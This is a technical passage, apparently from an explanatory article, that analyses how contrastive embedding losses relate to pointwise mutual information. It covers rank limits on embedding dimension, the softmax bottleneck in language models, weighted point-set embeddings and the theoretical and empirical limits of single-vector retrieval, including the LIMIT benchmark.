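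They add that the ideal cosine would be 1 for crops of the same photograph and −1 for crops of different photographs, though having too few dimensions may prevent this. With more than two photographs, the limit of n/(n − 1) above rules it out in any number of dimensions.

Later comparisons suggest that ease of training explains much of the difference. In *Understanding Self-supervised Contrastive Learning through Supervised Objectives* (2025), cosine similarity scored 65.98, negative Euclidean distance 10.63 and the unnormalised inner product 0.43. Training appears to have failed for the inner product, since its score is so close to zero, so this result gives little evidence about whether a well-fitted inner product would make a worse encoder.

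Feng and Watanabe compared the two similarities in several settings. For images and captions, the table below shows the percentage of queries whose true match ranked first. For text search, it shows NDCG, on a scale of 0 to 100, averaged over the BEIR search benchmarks. Contriever and RetroMAE are text encoders already trained for search, and Qwen3 is a general language model.

| Training | Cosine | Inner product |
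|---|---|---|
| CLIP-style, finding the caption | 38.4 | 25.1 |
| CLIP-style, finding the image | 28.0 | 19.5 |
| Contriever, fine-tuned | 41.0 | 43.5 |
| RetroMAE, fine-tuned | 38.3 | 40.1 |
| Contriever's architecture, from random weights | 24.4 | 13.4 |
| Qwen3, fine-tuned on 503,000 examples | 44.8 | 13.4 |

The inner product outperformed cosine similarity only when training started from an encoder already specialised for search. Its range is unlikely to be the reason, since the text experiments used τ = 0.05, at which cosine scores can have an average gap of about 20 nats. Feng and Watanabe attribute the gains to the lengths of the vectors. The length of a document's vector affects the document's rank, and the length of a query's vector changes the effective temperature for that query during training.

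Normalising only one side did better still. Contriever reached 44.0 with only the queries normalised, while RetroMAE reached 41.2 and Qwen3 45.3 with only the documents normalised. When only the documents are normalised, the largest possible gap between two scores for a query is 2/τ times the length of the query vector, so scores can vary more for a specific query than for a vague one. PMI also varies more for specific queries, but these experiments measured search quality and did not compare the scores with known PMI values.

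## Choosing the embedding dimension: which PMI tables fit

Two separate encoders can reproduce any finite PMI table if their embeddings have enough dimensions. The encoders assign a vector to each row and each column, and the inner products of these vectors can reproduce a table of rank r only if the vectors have at least r dimensions. A table with a million rows can have rank 3 and therefore need fewer dimensions than a four-row table of rank 4.

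### The rank limit

Inner products of d-dimensional embeddings form a score matrix of rank at most d, and dividing by τ does not change the rank. At the optimum of the symmetric softmax loss, the score is PMI plus a constant C. With f(x) and g(y) for the two embeddings, this means

PMI(x, y) = f(x)·g(y)/τ − C

The right-hand side is the inner product of (f(x)/τ, −C) and (g(y), 1), which have d + 1 entries each. A d-dimensional model can therefore match a PMI table exactly only if the table has rank at most d + 1, whatever the temperature τ and constant C. *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric* proves this bound and concludes that capturing PMI completely would take more dimensions than there are intrinsically different items in the data, which is infeasible in practice.

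The same proof covers the one-directional softmax loss, with c(x) in place of C. Changing the target from PMI to log p(y|x) adds log p(y) to every entry in column y. This changes the rank by at most one, so almost the same limit applies to ordinary classifiers.

The bound rules out an exact match, but the unavoidable error can be small. Suppose a million equally common images each appear with their own caption 99.8% of the time and with a random other caption otherwise. PMI is 13.8 nats for matched pairs and −6.2 nats for mismatched ones, and an exact fit needs 999,999 dimensions.

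Suppose each image and its caption share a random unit vector in 512 dimensions, and τ is 0.05. Every matched pair then scores 20, and the mismatched scores scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 0.88. Apart from this scatter, the scores equal PMI plus 6.2. With many candidates, the softmax loss is only about 0.001 nats above its minimum, although the model has about 2,000 times too few dimensions. The errors barely raise the loss because they all fall on mismatched pairs, which rarely occur together. The PMI estimates for those pairs are still off by nearly a nat.

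### Four images and four captions

A missing dimension matters more when there are few items and the association is moderate. Suppose each of four images has a joint probability of 0.19 with its own caption and 0.02 with each of the other three. Every marginal probability is 0.25, so PMI is log(0.19/0.0625) = 1.112 for a match and log(0.02/0.0625) = −1.139 for a mismatch.

This table has rank 4, but adding 0.577 to every entry lowers the rank to 3. Three dimensions are therefore enough. Each image can share one of these embeddings with its caption:

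(1, 1, 1)/√3, (1, −1, −1)/√3, (−1, 1, −1)/√3, (−1, −1, 1)/√3

These are the corners of a regular tetrahedron. The cosine is 1 for a match and −1/3 for a mismatch, a gap of 4/3. The PMI gap is 2.251, so τ must be (4/3)/2.251 = 0.592. The scores are then 1.689 and −0.563, each equal to the PMI plus 0.577. The tetrahedron is a simplex, a set of points that are all equally far apart. A simplex with n points needs n − 1 dimensions.

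Two dimensions are not enough. A table with equal entries off the diagonal and four higher entries on it has rank at least 3, so a two-dimensional model cannot keep the mismatched scores equal. It can still put the right caption first for every image, for example by spacing the four pairs a quarter turn apart on a circle. The best temperature for this arrangement is 0.603, which gives the following results for each image:

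| Caption | True p(y\|x) | Model's p(y\|x) | PMI below the match | Score below the match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own | 0.76 | 0.706 | 0 | 0 |
| Each of its two neighbours | 0.08 | 0.134 | 2.25 | 1.66 |
| The opposite one | 0.08 | 0.026 | 2.25 | 3.32 |

The model assigns a neighbouring caption five times the probability of the opposite one, although the two are equally likely in the data. With many candidates, the loss is 0.065 nats above its minimum, about 11% of the table's MI of 0.572 nats. Which captions become neighbours is arbitrary, so two training runs could rank the mismatched captions differently.

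### Infinitely many items in three dimensions

The number of items does not determine the rank. Let x and y be two standard Gaussian variables with correlation ρ. Dividing their joint density by the product of their marginal densities and taking the logarithm gives

PMI(x, y) = −½ log(1 − ρ²) + ρxy/(1 − ρ²) − ρ²(x² + y²)/(2(1 − ρ²))

The first term is a constant. The others contain only xy, x² and y², so three coordinates reproduce them. With κ = ρ²/(2(1 − ρ²)), suitable embeddings at τ = 1 are

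f(x) = (ρx/(1 − ρ²), x², 1) and g(y) = (y, −κ, −κy²)

Three dimensions therefore recover PMI, up to a constant, for infinitely many values of x and y. The softmax loss for choosing y needs only two dimensions, because c(x) can absorb the x² term. Adding a learned bias for each x and each y would leave only the product xy, which needs one dimension.

The density ratio of the same two variables has infinite rank. Mehler's expansion, a classical formula, writes it as

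p(x, y)/(p(x)p(y)) = 1 + ρxy + ρ²(x² − 1)(y² − 1)/2 + …

The series continues with polynomials of every degree, multiplied by ever higher powers of ρ. Each term needs its own coordinate, so no finite number of dimensions gives the ratio exactly.

*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) analyses a similar case with discrete items, where each word has m yes-or-no attributes, so there are 2ᵐ words. The logarithm of the co-occurrence table has rank at most m + 1, because each attribute adds one term. With eight attributes, 256 words need at most nine dimensions. In the raw table of co-occurrence probabilities, the attributes' effects multiply, which creates a separate pattern for every combination of attributes. In the paper's tests on completing analogies such as "man is to woman as king is to queen", vectors fitted to the logarithm did better than those fitted to the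 raw table.

### Hidden classes: a simple ratio with a complicated logarithm

Other data reverse this comparison. Suppose there are two equally common hidden classes, and x and y are independent once the class is known. Let a(x) be the probability that x belongs to the first class minus the probability that it belongs to the second, and define b(y) in the same way. The density ratio is then 1 + a(x)b(y), which has rank 2. PMI is its logarithm:

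log(1 + ab) = ab − (ab)²/2 + (ab)³/3 − …

Every power of ab needs another coordinate, so the rank of the PMI table grows with the number of different values that a and b take. For weak associations, the first term, ab, is close to the PMI. But the approximation is worse for strong associations. When a and b are 0.9 or −0.9, the PMI is 0.59 if the signs agree and −1.66 if they differ, while the first term gives 0.81 and −0.81.

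Freyaldenhoven (2026), in *When Can We Work in Embedding Space?*, proves the general result for documents that mix K topics. If no topic is redundant and the mixtures vary enough, the table of density ratios minus 1 has rank exactly K − 1. The table of the ratios' logarithms generally has full rank, which can be as high as the number of words in the vocabulary. However, if each word belongs to only one topic, its rank is at most K.

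Again, we can infer little about the size of the errors from full rank. Freyaldenhoven generated random topics and mixtures and measured how much of the PMI table lies in its K − 1 largest components, as a share of the sum of the absolute eigenvalues. With 2,500 words, the share was 0.905 for two topics and 0.991 for 50. However, these random tables contain very weak associations. With 50 topics mixed this evenly, the formulas imply that a word co-occurs with itself only about 2% more often than chance on average, and the logarithm is almost linear in that range. Freyaldenhoven notes that the approximation gets worse when each document concentrates on fewer topics. Such documents also produce the strong associations that people usually use PMI to find.

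### Fitting the ratio: the spectral contrastive loss

If the density ratio has a lower rank than its logarithm, it may be better to fit the ratio directly. HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss*, proposed a loss that does this:

−2 × (average of s(x, y) over positive pairs) + (average of s(x, y′)² over random pairs)

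Here the score s is the inner product, with no exponential. If r is the density ratio, the loss equals the average of (s − r)² over random pairs, minus a term that does not depend on the model. The best unrestricted score is therefore r itself, with no offset.

This loss also has an exact solution in d dimensions, provided that the encoders can place every item freely. Multiplying each squared error by its weight p(x)p(y) turns the problem into an ordinary least-squares fit to the normalised table

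A(x, y) = p(x, y)/√(p(x)p(y))

A singular value decomposition writes such a table as a sum of rank-one tables, each with a size called its singular value. By the Eckart-Young theorem, the best fit of rank d keeps the d largest terms. HaoChen and colleagues prove the same for a shared encoder trained on altered copies of photographs, where the optimal embeddings consist of the top eigenvectors of A, apart from rescaling and rotation. Softmax losses have no comparable general formula for their low-dimensional optimum.

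The first singular value of A is always 1, and its term gives every pair a score of 1, the ratio for independent items. One dimension therefore encodes a constant that carries no information about association. In the four-by-four table, the singular values are 1, 0.68, 0.68 and 0.68, so the spectral loss needs four dimensions for an exact fit and the softmax loss needs three.

With three dimensions, the spectral fit has to drop one of three equally large terms. One of the equally good solutions estimates the ratio as 2.36 for a match, 1.00 for two of the mismatches and −0.36 for the third, when the true values are 3.04 for a match and 0.32 for any mismatch. A negative ratio has no logarithm, so this model gives no PMI for some pairs. The estimated ratio can also be negative for the Gaussian variables. At ρ = 0.8, the first three terms of Mehler's expansion give −0.6 for x = 2 and y = −1,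 where the true ratio is 0.0002. A softmax-trained model always implies a positive ratio because it uses exp s.

For data with K hidden classes, the spectral loss is the better choice because K dimensions are enough to represent the ratio exactly, and the logarithm of that ratio is the PMI. HaoChen and colleagues also report that image features trained with this loss matched or outperformed several strong baselines, including one trained with the softmax loss, without requiring large batches.

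Johnson, El Hanchi and Maddison (2022), in *Contrastive Learning Can Find An Optimal Basis For Approximately View-Invariant Functions*, connect the two approaches through the density ratio for two altered copies of the same photograph, which they call the positive-pair kernel. A kernel is a similarity function that equals an inner product of feature vectors, which may be very long. For the positive-pair kernel, each copy's feature vector has one entry per photograph in the collection, which depends on how likely that photograph is to produce the copy. The spectral loss fits this kernel with an inner product, while the softmax and binary losses fit it with the exponential of one. This exponential is itself a kernel with infinitely many features, so a d-dimensional softmax model can represent density ratios of rank far above d.

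Johnson and colleagues then extract the leading components of a trained kernel with kernel PCA, a form of principal component analysis that needs only the similarities. For the exact positive-pair kernel, these are the functions that change least between two copies of the same photograph. A component with eigenvalue λ and unit variance has an average squared change of 2 − 2λ. One can therefore compute the spectral components from a model already trained with the softmax loss, if its scores are accurate enough.

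They tested this on two artificial tasks for which they could calculate the true kernel, one with points on a grid and one with handwritten digits. Softmax, binary and spectral models could all recover the components well after tuning. Reducing the output dimension made recovery worse, as did forcing the embeddings of an inner-product kernel to have equal length. For exponential kernels of fixed-length embeddings, removing the learned constant from the score also made recovery worse. These are among the few experiments that compare learned ratios with known ones, though they use much simpler data than photographs and captions.

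### Which errors a low-rank fit makes

When the table does not fit exactly, the loss determines how the errors are distributed across its entries. Freyaldenhoven describes word2vec, the full softmax and GloVe (another method for learning word vectors) as low-rank fits with different weights. The weights affect which approximation is best only when the rank is too low for an exact fit.

We can compare the losses by how much a small error in the PMI of one pair increases each of them. For the binary loss, the increase is proportional to p(x)p(y) × kr/(r + k), where r is the density ratio and k is the number of negatives per positive. For the softmax loss with many candidates, it is proportional to p(x)p(y) × r, once we subtract the average error for that x. For the spectral loss, it is proportional to p(x)p(y) × r². The table gives these increases relative to the increase for an independent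 pair with the same marginals.

| PMI (nats) | Density ratio | Binary, k = 5 | Softmax | Spectral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4.6 | 0.01 | 0.012 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4.6 | 100 | 5.7 | 100 | 10,000 |

Errors in strongly negative PMI values again add very little to the loss, but the losses differ widely for positive values. Under the binary loss, a pair's weight stops growing once its ratio is well above k, while a model trained with the spectral loss uses its dimensions for the strongest associations. The factor p(x)p(y) gives common items more weight in all three losses. If two words are each a thousand times rarer than two others, the same error at the same PMI adds a million times less to the loss. Rare pairs can have the highest PMI, but getting any one of them right does little to reduce a low-dimensional model's loss.

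In 2014, Levy and Goldberg compared word2vec's trained vectors with the ideal, the exact shifted PMI table. The vectors' loss stayed above the table's, but the gap narrowed as the dimension increased from 100 to 1,000.

More recent theory replaces the word2vec loss with a quadratic approximation, whose low-dimensional solution is easier to analyse. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) uses this approach and describes the resulting target, M*, as a very close approximation to PMI. In terms of the density ratio r, the target is

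M* = 2(r − 1)/(r + 1) = 2 tanh(PMI/2)

M* approximates PMI closely only for weak associations. For the park and "a dog", the PMI is 0.470 and M* is 0.462. But M* cannot exceed 2, so a PMI of 5 becomes 1.97 and a PMI of 10 becomes 1.9998. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) regards the limited range as an advantage, because M* keeps the order of the PMI values and stays finite. A pair that never occurs gets −2 instead of minus infinity.

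In this theory, the leading eigenvectors of the target determine how the word vectors are arranged, so broad patterns that affect many words take priority over exceptions in single pairs. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) extends the idea to language models by analysing the singular vectors of a centred table that records which words can follow which contexts. It argues that concepts emerge during training as the table's principal components. However, its training formulas assume simplified networks, and exact solutions require a squared loss and very small initial weights.

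### The softmax bottleneck in language models

Language models have the same rank limit. The last layer of a typical model scores each of the V tokens (words or word fragments) in its vocabulary by taking the inner product of a D-dimensional vector for the token with one for the preceding text. The table of scores therefore has rank at most D, which is usually much smaller than V. *MultiHashFormer* (2026) sets out the 2018 argument for why this matters. Any two score tables that give the same probabilities differ in rank by at most one, so no D-dimensional model can match the true log probabilities if their rank exceeds D + 1. Researchers call this the softmax bottleneck.

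*Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) shows that the limit on what a model can represent is weaker than it seems. With only two dimensions, a model can give the most likely token its correct probability to any desired precision, however large the vocabulary. The circle in the four-by-four example suggests why. The token vectors can all point in different directions, and the text vector can point towards the most likely token, with a length that sets that token's probability. The probabilities of the other tokens may still be wrong, and fitting a PMI table requires those too.

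Godey and Artzi argue that the more serious problem is in training. The gradient, which specifies how the scores should change, has V numbers for each text, but the last layer passes only D numbers back to the rest of the network. In five families of language models, including Llama 3 and Qwen 3, the part that the last layer removes was 95 to 99% as long as the whole gradient. The removed and remaining parts are perpendicular, so the remaining part is 14 to 31% as long as the whole gradient, which agrees with the cosine similarities of about 0.1 to 0.3 that they measured between those two.

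To test the effect, they trained eight models of about 2 billion parameters. All eight had the same main network, 4,096 numbers wide, but the rank of the last layer was limited to different values between 32 and 4,096. The model with the highest rank needed 700 million tokens to reach the loss that the model with rank 32 reached after about 11 billion. A lower rank also restricts what the model can represent, so this comparison does not isolate the gradient problem.

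A second experiment shows more clearly that having enough dimensions to represent a table does not guarantee that training will find it. Godey and Artzi trained models with 576 dimensions on an artificial language in which every text repeats one symbol. In theory, a model with only two dimensions can predict such texts almost perfectly. They varied the vocabulary from 1,024 to 131,072 symbols. Learning became harder as the vocabulary grew, and for the largest vocabularies no learning rate they tried worked properly.

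More flexible output layers can raise the rank of the scores, but the gradient still passes back through D numbers. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) also describes the bottleneck as a limit on both representation and training. In contrastive learning, the feedback each image gets from a batch of 2,048 captions likewise passes through an embedding of perhaps 512 numbers, but Godey and Artzi tested only language models.

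### Weighted point sets

*Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric* tries to escape the rank limit without making d larger. Each encoder outputs several points v with weights w, and the similarity of an image and a caption is

Σ wᵢ wⱼ k(vᵢ, vⱼ)

where the sum runs over every pairing of an image point with a caption point, and k is a kernel. With a Gaussian kernel, for example, k falls from 1 towards 0 as two points move apart. Such a kernel corresponds to an inner product of infinitely long feature vectors, so the dimension of the points no longer limits the rank.

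The paper proves that this similarity can approximate PMI to any desired accuracy for every pair at once. The theorem assumes that the association between image and caption depends only on hidden variables that lie in a bounded region and have at most d dimensions each. It also assumes that PMI changes at a limited rate as these variables change, which excludes pairs that never occur.

The proof represents each image by a single point with weight 1, placed at the image's hidden variables. It divides the captions into finitely many small regions and picks a representative caption from each. A weighted sum of kernels approximates the representative's PMI with every image, and all captions in the region use the same weights and points. The proof does not bound the number of points needed. Under the same assumptions, ordinary inner products can also approximate the PMI as closely as desired if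 d can grow, so the theorem uses more points instead of more dimensions.

In the experiments, the encoders produced 197 points per image and 77 per caption, each with 512 dimensions. Comparing them directly would take 15,169 kernel evaluations per image-caption pair. The experiments instead used random Fourier features, which approximate a kernel by an inner product of finite vectors. Each item's embedding joined the weighted sum of its points to the weighted sum of their random Fourier features. This embedding had 1,536 dimensions during training and 1,024 in evaluation. The similarity used in evaluation is therefore still an inner product, with rank at most 1,024.

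All three models were trained on CC3M, about 3 million image-caption pairs. One used only the linear kernel, so its embedding is the weighted sum of the points, a vector of 512 numbers. The other two combined the linear kernel with a nonlinear one, either a Gaussian or an inverse multiquadric, which falls off more slowly with distance than the Gaussian. The table gives average accuracy on 13 image-classification benchmarks. Zero-shot classification compares images with captions that name the classes, and a linear probe trains a simple classifier on the image embeddings.

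| Kernel | Numbers per embedding in evaluation | Zero-shot (%) | Linear probe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear only | 512 | 27.25 | 67.40 |
| Linear and inverse multiquadric | 1,024 | 27.04 | 68.23 |
| Linear and Gaussian | 1,024 | 26.75 | 69.01 |

An ordinary CLIP model trained on the same data reached 67.00% with the linear probe, and the paper reports that the point-set method also beat it on the zero-shot average. But the zero-shot gain cannot come from a higher rank, because the linear variant, which has no nonlinear features, did best. Unlike CLIP, that variant combines the outputs for all parts of an image or caption instead of using one, and its embeddings can vary in length, so its score is not bounded as a cosine is.

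In the linear probe, the nonlinear kernels scored 0.83 and 1.61 percentage points higher than the linear variant. Their classifier also received twice as many inputs, which could help even if the scores were no closer to PMI. Another test avoids this difference by using the image encoder's output before its final projection, without random features. After training on CC12M, a larger collection, CLIP averaged 81.03% and the nonlinear models 82.52% and 82.71%. Some of the improvement is therefore in the encoder itself, but it could come from the way the model combines its outputs rather than from the nonlinear kernel.

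Allowing negative weights mattered far more than the choice of kernel. Forcing all weights to be positive reduced zero-shot accuracy on CC3M to 4.22%. Training with only the nonlinear kernel failed on the same data.

The reported experiments neither compare the point-set models with an ordinary CLIP model whose embeddings are equally wide nor measure how closely each model fits known PMI values. Both tests would be needed to attribute the gains to rank. The results are therefore stronger evidence for weighted point sets as a way to train encoders than for the rank argument behind them.

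## When only the ranking of matches has to be right

A search engine has to put the right documents at the top of its list, and it can do so with scores that are far from PMI. Fitting PMI exactly for the million images with one caption each takes 999,999 dimensions, but ranking the right caption first every time takes only two.

Two dimensions are enough to rank each image's own caption first. If n image-caption pairs are spaced evenly around a circle, with each image at the same point as its caption, an image has a cosine of 1 with its own caption and at most cos(2π/n) with any other. The right caption therefore leads by 1 − cos(2π/n), or about 2π²/n² for large n. With 1,000 pairs, the gap is 0.00002. With more than about 18,000, it is smaller than the spacing between 32-bit floating-point numbers just below 1, and rounding can make the ranking wrong. The scores also give almost no information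 about PMI. With 1,000 pairs and CLIP's lowest temperature, 0.01, an image scores only 0.002 nats higher with its own caption than with the next one on the circle.

### Sign rank and margin

Theoretical work on search often starts from a relevance table, which has a 1 where a document is relevant to a query and a 0 everywhere else. The table's sign rank is the lowest rank of any score matrix that is positive where the table has a 1 and negative where it has a 0. A model with that many dimensions can separate relevant from irrelevant documents at a threshold of zero. Ranking allows a different threshold for each query, but *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) proves that this reduces the number of dimensions needed by at most one.

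Alon, Frankl and Rödl showed in 1985 that if no query has more than k relevant documents, the sign rank is at most 2k + 1, however many documents there are. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) give the proof in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* The documents are numbered, and document t has the vector (1, t, t², …, t²ᵏ). Each query's vector holds the coefficients of a polynomial of degree 2k, so its inner product with document t's vector is the polynomial's value at t. This value must be positive at the relevant documents and negative at the others, which requires at most 2k changes of sign, and a polynomial of degree 2k can change sign at any 2k places.

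For example, suppose that documents 2 and 5 out of six are relevant. The polynomial −(t − 1.5)(t − 2.5)(t − 4.5)(t − 5.5) equals 2.19 at both of them and at most −2.81 at the other four. The constant 1 in the document vectors adds the same amount to every document's score for a given query, so removing it does not change the ranking and leaves 2k dimensions. If every set of k documents is the correct answer to some query, and there are more than 3k documents, at least 2k dimensions are necessary.

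In these results, the gap can be any positive number, however small. For unit-length embeddings, a margin of m means that every relevant document has a cosine at least m above the query's threshold and every irrelevant one at least m below it, so the gap between the two groups is at least 2m. A query's embedding can move by any distance less than m without pushing a document across the threshold, so the margin measures how much noise and rounding a search can tolerate. For two relevant documents out of a million, the polynomial construction guarantees a margin of only about 4 × 10⁻²⁶.

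### How many dimensions a margin takes

The first version of Weller and colleagues' paper, from August 2025, used sign rank to argue that embeddings of limited dimension cannot return every combination of documents. Since sign rank depends only on k, this puts no limit on the size of the collection. The revised version requires a margin m and proves that if every set of k documents out of n is the answer to some query, then

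number of k-document sets ≤ (1 + 1/m)ᵈ

The proof compares two queries with different answers, where some document i belongs only to the first answer and some document j only to the second. Document i scores at least 2m higher than j for the first query and at least 2m lower for the second. Adding these two inequalities shows that the inner product of the difference between the queries and the difference between the documents is at least 4m. The difference between two unit vectors has length at most 2, so the queries must be at least 2m apart. Balls of radius m around all the queries therefore don't overlap, and they fit inside a ball of radius 1 + m. Since volume is proportional to the radius to the power d, at most ((1 + m)/m)ᵈ balls fit.

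With m = 0.1, the bound gives these minimum dimensions:

| Documents | k = 2 | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8 | 33 | 233 | 1,354 |
| 1 million | 12 | 52 | 425 | 3,296 |
| 1 billion | 17 | 81 | 713 | 6,177 |

No embedding can meet the requirement in the last two columns. *ℝ²ᵏ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) shows that when n is much larger than k, the gap cannot exceed about 1/√k, however many dimensions the embedding has. For example, if the document vectors are perpendicular, the best query vector points towards the average of its k documents. Its cosine is 1/√k with each of them and zero with the rest, so the gap is 1/√k. A margin of 0.1 needs a gap of 0.2, which is possible only up to k = 25.

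For k = 100, the largest possible margin is about 0.05, and at that margin the packing bound for a million documents falls from 425 dimensions to 335. For k = 1,000, sign rank alone requires 2,000 dimensions, so Weller and colleagues' warning that the required number of dimensions exceeds the number used in web search still holds.

Bangachev and colleagues ask how many dimensions are enough. They prove that if the best margin in unlimited dimensions is m, a number of dimensions proportional to log(n)/m² comes close to it. For all sets of k documents, the best margin is about 1/(2√k). A number of dimensions proportional to k log(n/k) is enough to reach a margin of this order, and they prove that fewer are not enough. For k = 2, k log(n/k) is 26 for a million documents and 40 for a billion.

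The proof takes the best document vectors in unlimited dimensions and projects them at random into fewer. For a given query, it reverses the vectors of all the irrelevant documents. A query vector with margin m and a threshold of zero exists exactly when every weighted average of these vectors has length at least m. For any weighted average, some plain average of T vectors is close enough, where T is of order 1/m². The projection therefore only has to preserve the lengths of at most (2n)ᵀ plain averages. The number of dimensions needed grows with the logarithm of that count, T log(2n).

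The result describes how the required dimension grows but doesn't give a practical figure. For all pairs among a million documents, at half the best margin, the proof's constants give about ten million dimensions, although one million, one for each document, is already enough.

The two bounds are compatible. Both grow with the logarithm of the collection's size and roughly in proportion to k, so people draw different conclusions from them mainly because they assume different values of k. Weller and colleagues expect users to ask for arbitrary combinations of documents, for example by joining unrelated topics with "or". They cite QUEST, a search dataset with 325,000 documents and 20 relevant ones per query, which allows 7 × 10⁹¹ possible sets of 20. The bound depends on the logarithm of this number, so at a margin of 0.1 it is only 89 dimensions. Dimension becomes a serious obstacle when queries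 have hundreds or thousands of relevant documents in arbitrary combinations.

### What training finds when the vectors are free

Weller and colleagues also tested how many dimensions training needs in practice. They dropped the encoders and optimized the vectors directly, using one unit vector for each document and one for each query. Every pair of documents had its own query, to which those two documents were relevant. For each number of dimensions, they added documents until training with a softmax loss no longer produced vectors that ranked both relevant documents first for every query.

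| Dimensions | Most documents solved |
|---|---|
| 4 | 10 |
| 12 | 47 |
| 20 | 120 |
| 30 | 261 |
| 45 | 626 |

A cubic curve fits these results closely. Extended to larger dimensions, it predicts a limit of about 500,000 documents at d = 512 and 4 million at d = 1,024. Weller and colleagues conclude that even the largest embeddings cannot represent all combinations at web scale.

However, the measurements stop at d = 45, and a construction that needs no training handles far more documents than the curve predicts. Each document gets a random unit vector, and each query is the sum of its two relevant documents' vectors, rescaled to unit length. Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the relevant documents have cosines near 0.71 with the query and the others have cosines near zero. Standard bounds on the largest deviations show that 512 dimensions can leave a gap between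 relevant and irrelevant cosines of at least 0.17 for all pairs among a million documents, and about 0.05 for all pairs among a billion. The cubic curve therefore cannot describe what 512-dimensional vectors can represent.

The choice of loss matters even in low dimensions. Bangachev and colleagues repeated the experiment for 20 to 240 documents with both the softmax and the sigmoid loss, and a trainable temperature. Their softmax results match Weller and colleagues' measurements, which imply 29 dimensions for 240 documents. The sigmoid loss reached a positive margin in close to five dimensions, the theoretical minimum for a threshold of zero, almost regardless of the number of documents. Its margins were also consistently larger.

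Suppose a query has two relevant documents with cosines of 0.6 and 0.5, and no other document exceeds 0.3. The ranking is right, and a threshold of 0.4 separates the relevant documents from the rest. The sigmoid loss for this query therefore approaches zero as the temperature falls, and does so faster for larger margins. Bangachev and colleagues' softmax loss has a separate term for each relevant document, and the two documents' probabilities can sum to at most 1. At τ = 0.01, the first document scores 10 nats above the second, so the second document's loss term is at least 10 nats, and it grows as the temperature falls. The softmax loss therefore pushes the two cosines to be equal, which ranking doesn't require.

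However, PMI requires equal scores if both documents are equally common and equally likely to be the query's partner. The sigmoid loss doesn't require equal scores here because the experiment labels each pair either positive or negative, never both, so the best scores are infinite and only their signs matter. If the negatives came from the marginal distribution, they would sometimes include relevant pairs, and the best score would again be PMI minus log k, where k is now the number of negatives per positive. The sigmoid loss's advantage in this experiment therefore depends on yes-or-no relevance and doesn't show that the loss recovers PMI in fewer dimensions.

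This explanation doesn't directly apply to the loss printed in Weller and colleagues' paper, which sums the probabilities of the relevant documents before taking the logarithm. This loss doesn't penalise unequal scores in the same way, but at a low temperature it can approach zero when only one of the two relevant documents outranks the rest. They report that the softmax loss worked best in their preliminary tests, and that developers of text models rarely use the sigmoid loss because it performs worse. Neither experiment with free vectors can show which loss is better for real encoders.

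### LIMIT: a test in plain language

To test real encoders, Weller and colleagues built a dataset called LIMIT. Each of its 50,000 documents names a person and lists fewer than 50 things the person likes. Each of the 1,000 queries asks who likes one particular thing, and exactly two documents answer it. All the answers come from the same 46 documents, which form 1,035 pairs, so the queries cover nearly every pair. A small version contains only those 46 documents.

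Recall is the percentage of relevant documents that the model places within a given number of top results. The table also includes two systems that don't compress a document into one vector. BM25 matches words. GTE-ModernColBERT keeps a vector for every token, finds the best match for each query token, and adds up the scores of those matches.

| Model | Dimensions | Full version, top 100 | Small version, top 2 |
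|---|---|---|---|
| Promptriever | 4,096 | 18.9 | 54.3 |
| GritLM | 4,096 | 12.9 | 38.4 |
| Gemini Embedding | 3,072 | 10.0 | 33.7 |
| Qwen3 Embedding | 4,096 | 4.8 | 19.0 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | One vector per token | 54.8 | 83.5 |
| BM25 | Word matching | 93.6 | 97.8 |

When Weller and colleagues cut Promptriever's embeddings from 4,096 dimensions to 32, its recall on the small version fell from 54.3% to 6.1%. They take this as evidence that dimension limits performance. But in the experiment with free vectors, 12 dimensions were enough for all pairs among 46 documents, and an encoder trained on the test queries themselves reached 85.5% recall with 32 dimensions. Training on similar queries about other things raised top-10 recall on the full version to only 2.8%, even with 1,024 dimensions.

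*On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings* (S, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues that dimension alone cannot explain these failures, since 2k + 1 dimensions suffice. That argument allows minute margins, but a more robust scheme also solves most of LIMIT. It gives each likeable thing a random vector in 4,096 dimensions and represents each document by the sum of the vectors for the things it lists. The query vector for one thing has a cosine of about 0.14 with the two documents that list it, while the highest cosine among the other 50,000 documents is typically about 0.07. This scheme is a compressed form of word matching, and it works for new queries without training on pairs.

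The newest results also point to training as the cause of failure. Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, froze the document embeddings of two models and searched for the best vector for each query. For every LIMIT query, they found a vector that ranked both relevant documents above all others, even with the 768 dimensions of DistilBERT, a small, older text encoder. They then trained the query encoders on 700 of the queries and tested them on the other 300. A version of Qwen3 Embedding with 2,560 dimensions had a recall of 100% on the training queries and 6.8% on the new ones. GTE-ModernColBERT reached 99.8% on the new ones.

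Wikum and colleagues found the same pattern on BRIGHT, a set of search tasks that require reasoning, where the Qwen3 model averaged 98.2% on training queries and 24.5% on new ones. Suitable query vectors almost always existed. The clearest exception among their 20 datasets was a collection of medical papers with nearly 500 relevant documents per query, where the best vectors they found reached 49% with DistilBERT and 74% with Qwen3. This fits the theory, in which dimension matters when k is large.

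However, the existence of a good query vector doesn't prove that the query encoder is at fault. LIMIT assigns its pairs arbitrarily, so a vector can select two documents without reflecting anything their embeddings record about what those people like. That information may be missing from the document embeddings as much as from the query embeddings.

Wikum and colleagues also construct a task for which a small query network with perfect recall exists but is hard to learn. Each document has a binary code, and each bit of the right code depends on whether the query contains an odd or even number of words from a hidden list, so changing one word can change the answer completely. A learner that uses only limited-precision averages over the training data needs exponentially many such averages to do better than chance. Solving linear equations on individual examples recovers the hidden lists quickly,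 so the difficulty is specific to learners that rely on averages. Real search tasks may be very different from this one.

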